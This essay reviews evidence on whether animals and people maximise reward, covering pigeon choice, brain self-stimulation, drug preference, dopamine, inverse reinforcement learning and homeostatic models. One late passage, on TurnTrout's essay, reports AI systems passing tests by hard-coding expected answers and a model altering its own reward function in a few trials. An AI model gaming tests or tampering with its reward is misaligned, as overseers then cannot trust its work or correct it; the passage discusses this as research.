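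Perhaps seeing a signal that food is coming is itself rewarding, as information seemed to be for the monkeys in the Luck Lab's account. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (Smith, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) lets us check how much that reward would have to be worth. One option led to a signal for certain food half the time and to darkness the other half, while the other always led to a signal that meant a 50 per cent chance of food. Both gave the same amount of food on average. The researchers then reduced how often the signal for certain food appeared, first to 25 per cent of the time and then to 12.5 per cent. The pigeons still preferred that option, although it now gave only a quarter as much food as the other. A maximiser would do this only if seeing the signal were worth more than three times as much as the food it announced. It seems more likely that the pigeons cared about how good the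 signal was and largely neglected how often it appeared.

Not all other species share this preference. González-Barriga and Orduña (2024), in *Rats’ performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*, report that rats choose the option with more food in most studies, whereas starlings behave like pigeons. But *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes rats as gamblers too. People who said they gambled chose the poorer option 56.5 per cent of the time in a similar game described in *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors*, compared with 23 per cent for those who did not gamble.

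A preference for good signals could work well in the wild. In the usual version of the task, the light stays on for ten seconds before the outcome. If a pigeon could leave as soon as it saw the red light and try again at once, it would get 10 pellets for every ten seconds of waiting, compared with 3 from the safe option. The experimenter makes it wait through the red light, which a bird looking for seeds would have no reason to do. Impatience may also be useful in the wild. *Effect of Environmental Enrichment on the Brain and on Learning and Cognition* points out that competitors often take food that an animal waits for.

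### Limits or a different aim

These explanations treat the animals as boundedly optimal, meaning they do as well as their memory, attention and computing power allow. Unlike a satisficer, a boundedly optimal agent takes a better result whenever it can find one.

Kubanek and Snyder give the most detailed account of such a limit. Two monkeys chose between targets that gave different amounts of liquid, and the better target changed every 7 to 17 trials. The monkeys chose the better target about 61 per cent of the time when it gave 1.5 times as much liquid as the other, and about 73 per cent of the time when it gave three times as much. They could have got more liquid by choosing it more often. The researchers' model suggests that the monkeys were poor at comparing the two values because the brain cells that represent value are noisy. The number of cells needed grows exponentially as the comparison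 becomes more precise, so the extra liquid might not justify the extra cells.

That may be true, but the researchers inferred the poor comparison from the monkeys' choices. If we can always add whatever limit would make a choice optimal, the claim that animals maximise reward becomes as hard to refute as when we infer the reward from their behaviour. We should measure the limit separately, as we can with the rats' hearing by testing it on trials where both sides give the same reward.

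Another defence is that the animals had not finished learning. Zhu and Erlich favour this explanation for their rats, whose task changed repeatedly during training. The rats also let the result of one trial influence the next, although the trials were unrelated. But more experience does not always help. Kubanek and Snyder's monkeys had already trained for four to six months. Scientific American's *Pigeons, Like Humans, Can Behave Irrationally* reports that Zentall's pigeons chose the safe option at first and switched to the gamble later. People who received the medium hint, however, chose the quicker dispenser more often as the session went on, from 58 per cent of the time in the first two-thirds to 73 per cent in the last third.

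Most of these failures look like an imperfect pursuit of reward. A meliorator always moves towards whichever option is giving more reward, and this rule would maximise reward if choices had no hidden effects. The rats responded in the right direction to the size of the reward and the penalty for leaving, and people earned more once they understood the machine. If people had been pursuing something other than reward, a hint about how to earn money should have made little difference.

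The pigeons are the best candidates for having an aim other than maximising reward, since they had plenty of experience and still shifted away from choosing the option with more food. But they chose the larger amount when the lights were uninformative, so they care about food.

The experiments are therefore much better evidence than idle behaviour that animals and people are not perfect reward maximisers. They are weaker evidence that the mind is a set of thermostats. A thermostat stops when it reaches its set point, whereas a meliorator in the example of A and B keeps choosing A even as its earnings fall from 3 to 1.

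## Animals and people who can get reward directly

When a pigeon in a choice experiment gets food, its brain produces a signal. If the pigeon were trying to maximise that signal, it should prefer producing the signal directly to everything else. Since the 1950s experimenters have been able to offer animals something like this by running a wire into the brain. Addictive drugs are another way to do it, because they act directly on some of the same circuits.

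### Pressing a pedal for current

The psychologist James Olds was passing short bursts of current into a rat's brain as it explored an open area when he noticed the rat returning to the place where it had last received one (National Academy of Sciences, *Biographical Memoirs*, 1999). Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that rats would also work to stimulate themselves.

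Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the experiments that followed. Each press of a pedal gave a rat up to half a second of current, and it had to let go and press again to get more. How often it pressed depended on where the electrode was:

| Electrode site | Presses an hour |
|---|---|
| No current, after the first hour | About 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
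| Front of the hypothalamus | 400–1,100 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Part of the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps control eating and drinking. When pressing a pedal stimulated this region through electrodes, rats pressed for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats would also cross an electrified grid to reach the pedal. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to their feet for this stimulation than hungry rats did for food.

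These rats behaved as if no amount of stimulation were enough, but rats stimulated at some other sites behaved more as if they were aiming for a set level. A rat with an electrode in its forebrain pressed a pedal about 1,000 times whether it had the pedal for one hour a day or for 24 hours. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that both delivered current. Each press of one lever made the current slightly stronger, and each press of the other made it slightly weaker. Two rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range for hours. But a maximiser might do that too if stronger current had unpleasant effects, and Olds found that stronger current sometimes spread into areas where stimulation was punishing.

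Olds thought his results refuted a leading theory of the time, which held that reward was simply the reduction of a drive such as hunger. Stimulating one forebrain site made a rat eat almost 50 per cent more, yet the rat pressed over 1,000 times an hour to get the stimulation. This is also hard to reconcile with Slime Mold Time Mold's governors, because a rat that acts only to reduce errors should not work for something that seems to make it hungrier. However, Olds acknowledged that the current might have reached separate, neighbouring areas for hunger and reward.

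### Starving beside food

In 1965 two research groups independently reported that some hungry rats would press for brain stimulation instead of food, which psychologists call self-starvation. One explanation was that the current switched off the rats' hunger, in which case they were not giving up anything they wanted.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this with 16 rats. Each rat spent half an hour a day in a box with a water lever on one wall and a stimulation lever on the opposite wall. The rats got no water between sessions. The researchers later repeated the test with food. Eight rats almost completely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept pressing for both.

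The researchers had recorded when each rat stimulated itself. They then disconnected the stimulation lever and replayed the same pattern of current to the rat while it could press for food or water. The rats that had starved themselves now pressed for food and water about as much as usual. So they had neglected food because they were busy pressing the stimulation lever, not because the current had removed their hunger or thirst.

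All eight of these rats had electrodes in or near a bundle of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and none of the other rats had an electrode in that bundle. The eight had also pressed faster for stimulation before the choice began. Rossi and Stutz concluded that these rats neglected food because the stimulation was more rewarding, though they could not separate the effect of the stimulation's strength from that of its location.

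A patient reward maximiser would not starve itself for stimulation, although self-starvation can look like reward maximisation. Suppose a rat has 30 minutes a day with both levers, and each minute of stimulation is worth 1 unit. It needs ten of those minutes to eat enough to survive, and without food it will die after five days. If it spends all its time on stimulation, it gets 30 units a day and a total of 150 before it dies. If it eats first, it gets 20 units a day and passes 150 on the eighth day. If eating would let the rat live for a long time, starving would bring a higher return only if the rat valued each day's reward at less than about 80 per cent of the previous day's.

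A rat may well be that impatient, since animals in other experiments value a reward much less when it is delayed by a few seconds. It may also not know that it will starve. These rats could therefore be maximising reward over a short period while losing most of the reward they could have had.

### Sweet water or cocaine

Rats with nothing else to do will readily press a lever for cocaine. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers. One delivered 0.25 milligrams of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. Each day a rat tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart.

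Of the rats offered this choice, 94 per cent preferred the sweet water. Including the compulsory samples, they took about three doses of cocaine a day, whereas rats with free access took about 30 in the same time. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that caused convulsions, did not reverse the preference. Neither did delaying the sweet water by up to 18 seconds in a separate test. Eleven rats that had already taken cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks also came to prefer the sweet water.

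The rats seem to have found the taste of saccharin itself more rewarding than cocaine. Thirst does not explain their choice, since they preferred cocaine to plain water, and neither do calories, since saccharin has none. So maximising resources explains the choice no better than pursuing a drug high does.

*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues, 2010), from the same laboratory, measured how strongly rats prefer sweet water to cocaine by increasing the number of lever presses needed to get the water. The rats became indifferent between the two when sweet water took about eight times as many presses as cocaine. Even among the rats that had used cocaine most heavily, fewer than 15 per cent preferred cocaine.

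The researchers also used a test in which each reward takes more presses than the last, until the rat gives up. Rats worked about twice as hard for cocaine as for sweet water, suggesting that they valued cocaine more. Yet most of the same rats chose sweet water when they could have only one of the two. Cocaine is a stimulant, so each dose may have made them more active and more inclined to press. When the researchers added a ten-minute wait after each reward, the rats worked no harder for cocaine than for sweet water.

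Brain stimulation may have a similar effect. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of this research, describes how a rat that has just received stimulation is energised to seek more. Olds's rats may therefore have valued the current less than their thousands of presses an hour suggest. A direct choice between stimulation and food is a better test, and only half of Rossi and Stutz's rats chose stimulation.

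The results for cocaine may not apply to all species. Lenoir and colleagues cite an experiment in which every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. This may be because a pellet is less rewarding than a sweet drink, or because monkeys are more susceptible to cocaine than rats.

### Another rat behind the door

Venniro and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, offered rats company, instead of a sweet drink, as the alternative to a drug. One lever delivered the drug and the other opened a door to another rat. According to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), the rats chose to open the door more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine.

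The preference weakened when the researchers delayed the meeting or punished the rat for choosing it, so the rats were comparing the two options and not ignoring the drug. Rats that simply lost access to methamphetamine pressed the lever for it more often after 15 days than on the first day, but rats that had given it up for company did not.

These results are consistent with animals maximising reward, because company and sweetness are rewarding too. But the experiments rule out the simpler idea that animals must prefer anything that acts directly on the brain's reward circuits to anything that reaches those circuits through the senses.

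### People with electrodes

Very few people have been able to stimulate their own brains, and those who could had serious illnesses. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) described a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that the electrode also produced erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively.

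Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report. At worst, the patient stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and family, and she continued even though it disturbed her heartbeat. She sometimes begged her family to keep the device from her and then demanded it back.

She behaved much like the rats that ignored food, but her request for help suggests that she was not a consistent reward maximiser. The same would be true of a viewer who paid someone to stop them watching another episode. We cannot tell from a single case how many people would react as she did.

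### Dopamine and surprise

The usual candidate for the brain's reward signal is dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. The cells responded strongly to unexpected juice. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells responded to the light instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, their activity dropped when it was due.

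In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that these cells signal a reward prediction error, the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here Vₜ is the return that the animal expects at time t, and the other symbols are as in the formula for return. A positive error, δ, raises the animal's estimate, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose juice is worth 5 units, the light comes one step before it at an unpredictable time, and γ is 0.99:

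| Situation | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | 5 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 4.95 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice arrives | 4.95 | −5 |

If this is right, maximising reward can't mean maximising dopamine. A monkey that reliably gets the 5 units it expects has no error when the juice arrives, while one that expects 1 unit and gets 2 has a positive error. A monkey trying to maximise its errors would want to keep its expectations low. In the theory, the error is a correction that helps the animal learn which actions bring more juice, not something the animal is trying to get.

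Cocaine increases dopamine no matter how well the animal predicts the drug. In a simple version of the theory, the prediction error therefore never falls to zero, and the drug's estimated value should keep growing until it exceeds the value of everything else. Lenoir's rats contradict this because they chose sweet drinks over cocaine, even though experiments that Lenoir and colleagues reviewed found that cocaine raises dopamine far more. The researchers suggest that sweetness may act more strongly through the brain's natural opioids, or that cocaine is less attractive because it also activates circuits for stress.

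### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson think that dopamine is responsible for wanting but not for liking. By wanting they mean a pull towards a reward or anything associated with it, which need not be a conscious desire. Liking is the pleasure of having the reward. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* summarises their view that wanting depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile systems that do not need dopamine. *Can they Feel?*, an article about pleasure in patients who cannot communicate, lists learning as a third part of reward.

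Some of the best evidence that animals can like a reward without wanting it comes from rats in which Berridge and his colleagues had destroyed almost all the dopamine. These rats made no effort to eat and would have starved beside food without artificial feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do, apparently because they still liked it.

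People can also want something without liking it. In 1963 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a patient who could press buttons to stimulate several parts of his own brain. Although another button gave him more pleasure, he most often pressed one that made him feel he was about to recall a memory, and it frustrated him that he never could.

"Maximising reward" is therefore ambiguous even when the reward is inside the brain. If reward means whatever an animal wants most strongly at the time, animals maximise it almost by definition. If reward means liking, the claim is easier to test, and Heath's patient is a counterexample. Someone who keeps watching television without much pleasure may be another.

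### Turning down the shortcut

Many people who learn that heroin and cocaine are intensely pleasurable never try them. Most of those who try them do not become addicted. A large American survey in the early 1990s found that about 17 per cent of people who had used cocaine had become dependent at some point, as had about 23 per cent of those who had used heroin.

Declining a drug is weak evidence against reward maximisation because drugs cause severe harm. A patient maximiser who expected to lose her health and her job would refuse heroin however good it felt. To learn whether people want anything besides reward, we would have to offer them a way to get reward directly with no later harm.

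In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give a person any experience they chose. They would lie in a tank with electrodes in their brain, believing that they were making friends or writing a great book. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to use it, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do. If he was right, we care about more than how our lives feel.

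Felipe De Brigard published a different version of the question in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been connected to such a machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay in it or return to their real lives. He told some of them nothing about those lives, and told others what they would be like:

| Real life outside the machine | Chose to stay connected |
|---|---|
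| A prisoner in a high-security prison | 87% |
| No information | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If the students had cared about reality above everything else, they would have chosen the real life in prison. The half who turned down Monaco are more surprising, because they gave up both reality and a life they would probably have enjoyed more. De Brigard suggested that people prefer to keep whatever life they already have. If so, part of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine may be attachment to the status quo rather than a desire for contact with reality.

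His groups were small, and imagining such a choice is very different from making it. Attachment to a life may also be attachment to particular people in it, even simulated ones. A preference for the status quo doesn't support the view that people maximise reward, because someone who stays put because she is used to her life is not choosing the option with the most pleasure.

### Shaped by reward or aiming at it

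Reward could influence everything a person learns to do without being what they are trying to get. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay is mainly about AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, but its first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the pizza shop is nearby or that seeing friends will be fun. Next time, the person is more likely to think about friends and pizza, and need not think about reward at all.

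Turner contrasts this person with a "reward optimizer", who would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Someone can become a reward optimiser by thinking about reward beforehand. If they eat pizza because they expect it to activate their reward circuits, the reward will strengthen that motive.

In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. A learner of this kind does not predict what its actions will lead to. It simply becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward than usual. Suppose it has two actions with equal scores, so it chooses each half the time. It has been averaging 3 units of reward, and then the first action brings 5. A simple version of the rule raises that action's score by

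α × (5 − 3) × (1 − 0.5)

and lowers the other's by the same amount. With a learning rate, α, of 0.1, the change is 0.1, and under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, the learner will now choose the first action about 55 per cent of the time. Reward has changed what it does, but it has no aim of getting reward. If somebody added a button worth 100 units, nothing would draw the learner to it until it happened to press it.

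Olds's rats partly fit this description, because they began searching eagerly for the pedal only after their first burst of current. Turner gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that worked out the value of every possible action would eventually lead a person to travel there and take it, but people do not explore everything they could do, so most never find out how rewarding the drug would be for them.

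However, people and other animals also plan with a model of the world. Tolman's rats used what they knew of a maze as soon as there was food in it. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams reported an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and then became ill after eating the sugar away from the lever. When they got the lever back, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed it less, so they had evidently been pressing to get sugar. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before, apparently out of habit.

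Planning makes it possible to aim at reward, since a person who has read about a drug can predict that it will feel good. But a planner can judge outcomes in other ways. Adams's rats seem to have been aiming at sugar rather than a signal in their brains. A parent who refuses the experience machine may be aiming at her children's welfare, even if years of rewarding moments with them taught her to care about it.

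Turner acknowledges that people are somewhat motivated by reward itself. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. If pleasure is the reward, then by his own test most people are reward optimisers about pizza.

More recently, TurnTrout reassessed the essay after readers asked whether AI systems that cheat on their tasks had proved him wrong. He replied that a program that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to do the task, whereas a reward optimiser would try to increase the reward signal for its own sake. In one experiment by the AI company Anthropic, a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. He still rejects the claim that reward is by definition an agent's goal.

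But he now thinks AI systems are more likely to pursue reward directly than he did in 2022. He had argued that a learner could not make reward its main goal because it would know nothing about reward early in training. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so this training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

He thinks the original argument still seems to apply to people, who come to value friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system. This could explain why someone who has never used an electrode might refuse one. Those values offer less protection to someone who has already used one, because each use can strengthen the motive to use it again, as seems to have happened to the woman who neglected her family.

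## What kind of motivation would produce these cases

Someone who refuses an electrode may care about his friends more than about reward, or he may be a reward maximiser who finds his friends more rewarding than any electrode. Both explanations fit the refusal. The same ambiguity applies to lions resting in the shade, mice running in wheels and people memorising pi, so it is unclear how well behaviour can distinguish one kind of motivation from another.

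### One behaviour, many rewards

Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to infer rewards from behaviour. This task is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented methods for the inverse task in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), partly hoping to learn what natural systems, such as animals, maximise. They found that the same policy can be optimal under many different reward functions.

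That set always includes a reward function that gives every action zero. Under it, no action is better than any other, so a man who watches television every evening is maximising his reward, and so is a man who works every evening. Another function gives a man 1 for whatever he did and 0 for everything else. Both functions fit his behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than its alternatives by as much as possible, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. They also penalised more complicated functions, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. But an animal's real reward may be complicated, and its second-best option may be almost as good as its best. For instance, the rats that stayed too long at a lever lost only a few per cent of their sugar water.

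### Telling goals from mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour they observed was the best possible. Without that assumption the problem gets worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, a pair fits when

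p(R) = π

Any reward function can satisfy this equation if we choose a suitable planner. For a man who always watches television, three pairs that fit are:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for television, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for television, 0 for anything else |
| Watches television whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

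A more familiar explanation is that he would be happier seeing friends but gives too much weight to immediate pleasure. That also fits his behaviour, as does the opposite explanation, that he dislikes everything we think he likes and pursues it because he gets all his decisions backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for the simplest explanation that fits doesn't help to choose between the pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a pair. A program that already contains the man's policy needs only a few more lines to produce any pair in the table. The familiar account needs extra information, such as exactly how much weight he gives to the present, so its program is probably longer. The program for its mirror image is hardly any longer than that, because it only has to reverse two signs.

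The argument that the familiar account is longer is informal, and the results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. But watching the man for longer would not solve the problem, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. They conclude that the observer has to assume something about what people want or how they reason. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational.

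Researchers can study more than choices, however. They can ask people how they feel, or test a rat's hearing separately from its decisions. They still have to make assumptions, such as that a rat licking its lips likes its food, but these are much easier to defend than the assumption that a rat always chooses what it likes best.

### Getting a test back

The safest test is still to name the reward beforehand. If that isn't possible, a researcher can infer a reward function from some choices and use it to predict others. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a reward function should still be useful when the situation changes slightly.

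In the invented example of the man who could earn overtime pay, γ was 0.99, and he preferred television to overtime that would bring him a reward of 20 a hundred hours later. On these figures, he should go to work once that reward reaches about 32.5. If his reward rises in proportion to his pay, his employer would have to offer a little over 60 per cent more. If the employer offers double and he still stays at home, at least one of the figures is wrong.

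Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) developed a method that infers an animal's reward from its path through a maze and allows the reward to change over time, and applied it to mice exploring a labyrinth. A changing reward is more realistic than a fixed one, since a mouse may want water at one moment and a new tunnel at the next. It also lets researchers fit a wider range of behaviour, so it is more important to test the result on paths they did not use to infer the reward.

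Simplicity is useful in such tests because a reward function with a separate number for every evening can fit the man's whole past but can't predict tomorrow, whereas one with three numbers might. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss dividing a known policy into a reward and a planner. When an observer knows only part of the policy, simplicity can help predict the rest. But a successful prediction supports the reward and the planner together, and the mirror-image pair would have made the same prediction.

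Some patterns of choice count against a whole class of reward functions at once. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, cite work that lists five conditions under which maximising reward can express any goal. People can break these conditions, for instance when they find two options impossible to compare. A well-known example involving risk comes from the economist Maurice Allais:

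| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First | £1 million for certain | 10% chance of £5 million, 89% chance of £1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of £1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of £5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take A in the first choice and B in the second. But in both choices, switching from A to B replaces an 11 per cent chance of £1 million with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. So someone who maximises average reward and strictly prefers A in the first choice must also prefer it in the second, whatever rewards we assign to the three outcomes.

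A defender can reply that getting nothing feels worse to someone who could have had a guaranteed million. That may be true, but the defender should then find separate evidence that people feel this regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about what would be rational here and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

### "Reward is enough"

In 2021 the AI researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in "Reward is enough" that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of their examples, a squirrel that hides nuts, shows how a simple reward could produce complicated behaviour. The squirrel has to see, remember and control its movements, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) explains that all of these abilities could serve a single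 aim, such as reducing hunger.

An animal that maximises a discounted total of external and intrinsic rewards, minus a penalty for effort, will rest when the next meal isn't worth the work. It will run in a wheel if running is rewarding enough. A person with the same kind of motivation will memorise pi if mastery or fame is rewarding enough.

The main complaint against this account is that it fits nearly everything. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because its supporters mainly repeat that what we observe is consistent with it. *Reward is not enough* gives the example of entrepreneurs, who can typically expect little or no personal gain from innovating because most of the benefit goes to other people. We can count a sense of calling as part of the reward, but then it seems impossible to say exactly what entrepreneurs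 are maximising.

That is a good objection if someone adds a sense of calling to the explanation only because the money is too small to explain the behaviour. It is weaker if researchers can measure the sense of calling separately and use it to predict who will start a company. The same essay argues that criminals do not maximise reward, because they earn so little over their lives. This argument treats reward as income, so it counts only against the claim that people maximise resources.

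Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to expressing reward as a single number. Animals need food, water, safety and company, and these needs often conflict. Suppose a squirrel can forage in three places:

| Place | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 0 |
| Deep burrow | 0 | 10 |
| Hedge | 4 | 4 |

If the squirrel's reward is a weighted average of food and safety, then whatever the weights, the hedge scores 4 and either the field or the burrow scores at least 5. The squirrel therefore never chooses the hedge, even though the hedge would be a sensible choice for a squirrel that needs some food and some safety.

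This is a problem for weighted averages, but not for every way of combining aims into a single number. If we multiply food by safety, the hedge scores 16 and the other places score 0. Vamplew and colleagues have a better case when one aim has absolute priority over another. For example, a parent might never accept the slightest extra danger to its young for any amount of food. If danger and food can both vary continuously, no single number can represent that preference. In practice, an experimenter could hardly distinguish absolute priority from a very large weight, because nobody can offer an animal unlimited food.

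They also argue that pain and hunger cannot share one signal, since pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This is less convincing, because an animal that maximised a single return would also deal with pain first. A hand on a hot stove suffers more damage every second, whereas a slightly late meal does little harm.

### Rewards that restore a balance

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is an attempt to explain where some of an animal's rewards come from. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) define the most basic rewards as outcomes that meet the body's needs. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) explains that they treat the animal's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable the body regulates, such as water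 or temperature. The animal's drive depends on how far it is from the set point, and an outcome is rewarding if it brings the animal closer.

Let h be an animal's level of food, with a set point of 10, and let its drive be (10 − h)². The reward for eating is the fall in drive:

| Food level before eating | Drive before | Drive after one more unit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
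| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A unit of food is worth 11 to the animal when it is hungry but has negative value when it is full, so this maximiser stops eating when it reaches 10, even if more food takes no effort to get.

It is also minimising errors. Let Dₜ be the drive at time t, so that the reward for each step is Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. When we put these rewards into the formula for return, most of the terms combine, and the return from time 0 is

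G₀ = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its present drive, D₀, so it can raise its return only by lowering its future drives. Maximising reward is therefore the same task as minimising discounted errors. Keramati and Gutkin prove a similar equivalence between seeking reward and keeping the body stable. An animal in this model does both, though Slime Mold Time Mold treat error minimisation as an alternative to reward maximisation.

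Discounting also stops the animal from going hungry just to enjoy its next meal. If a full animal lets its food level fall to 9 and then eats, it first loses 1 and then gains 1. With a γ of 0.9, the later gain is worth only 0.9 at the start, so the animal does better by staying full. Without discounting, it would have no reason to prefer staying full to going hungry and then eating.

We can add a second need by making the total drive (10 − h)² + (10 − w)², where w is the animal's water level. When h is 4 and w is 7, a unit of food gives a reward of 11 and a unit of water gives 5, so the animal eats first. After three units of food, the two are equally rewarding. The larger need takes priority until it has shrunk to the size of the other, which is very close to how Slime Mold Time Mold's governors share control of the body.

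A homeostatic maximiser may still hoard. Suppose a squirrel is at its set point of 10 but will drop to 6 by morning, and there is a 25 per cent chance that it will find no food when it wakes. In that case, four stored nuts would cut its drive from 16 to 0, so the store adds 4 to its expected reward, before discounting. The squirrel should collect the nuts if the effort reduces its reward by less than that. A second store adds nothing unless the first might be lost. We would therefore expect limited hoarding, not the endless accumulation that Slime Mold Time Mold expect of a maximiser.

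Experiments with salt provide some of the best evidence that rewards depend on the body's needs. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported that rats learned to avoid a lever that always appeared before a squirt of very salty water into their mouths. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, even though they had not yet tasted salt while craving it.

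A rat that had stored only one value for the lever should have kept avoiding it until further experience changed that value. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) argues more generally that the reinforcing value of a nutrient should depend on appetite. The experiment also supports part of Vamplew and colleagues' case, that an agent can adapt at once to a change in its needs if it has learned about each kind of reward separately. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt, not just that it was bad, though they could still have combined all their needs into one number when deciding what to do.

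Other results are harder for the theory to explain. Lenoir's rats preferred saccharin to cocaine, even though saccharin contains no calories. The theory can explain this if the brain judges food by its taste before digestion, because it would then mistake saccharin for a source of calories. A more serious difficulty is that Olds's rats pressed for current that seemed to make them hungrier.

Wheel running and hobbies do not restore any obvious bodily balance. The theory could give mice a set point for exercise and Chao Lu a set point for competence, but a researcher can invent a set point as easily as an intrinsic reward. However, a set point also predicts that an animal will do more of something after going without it. Shutting mice out of a labyrinth for several hours, as Rosenberg and colleagues propose, would help to test this.

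### Keeping options open

Animals may move and explore because they want to perform as many different actions and reach as many different states as possible over the long run. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) call this the maximum occupancy principle in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. In their theory, an animal eats because it needs energy to keep moving.

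They measure variety by entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its choices more evenly over more options. An agent that is equally likely to take any of n actions has an entropy of ln n, or about 1.39 for four actions. One that can do only a single thing has an entropy of zero. Counting only the variety of actions, the agent maximises

H₀ + γH₁ + γ²H₂ + …

where Hₜ is the entropy of its choice at time t, averaged over the situations it may be in. With a γ of 0.9, always having four equally likely actions is worth about 13.9. Being dead is worth nothing, because a dead agent has no choices, so the agent will try to survive without any separate reward for staying alive.

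Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a simulation with four rooms and a source of food in a corner of each. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent that ran out died. The agent that maximised variety visited all four rooms. When its energy was low, it stopped wandering and went almost directly to the food. A second agent, which maximised food but sometimes acted at random, spent most of its time near one source. A third, which always moved at random, died before it had explored much.

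The variety-seeking agent resembles the thirsty mice that kept leaving the water port to explore. But comparing the two agents is a little unfair, because the second was rewarded only for food. An agent with an intrinsic reward for visiting new places might also have gone into all the rooms.

Another simulation showed a possible weakness. The researchers made one room noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring spot whatever it tried to do. When they also rewarded variety in what happened to the agent, it could become attracted to this room, depending on how much weight it gave to that variety and to the future.

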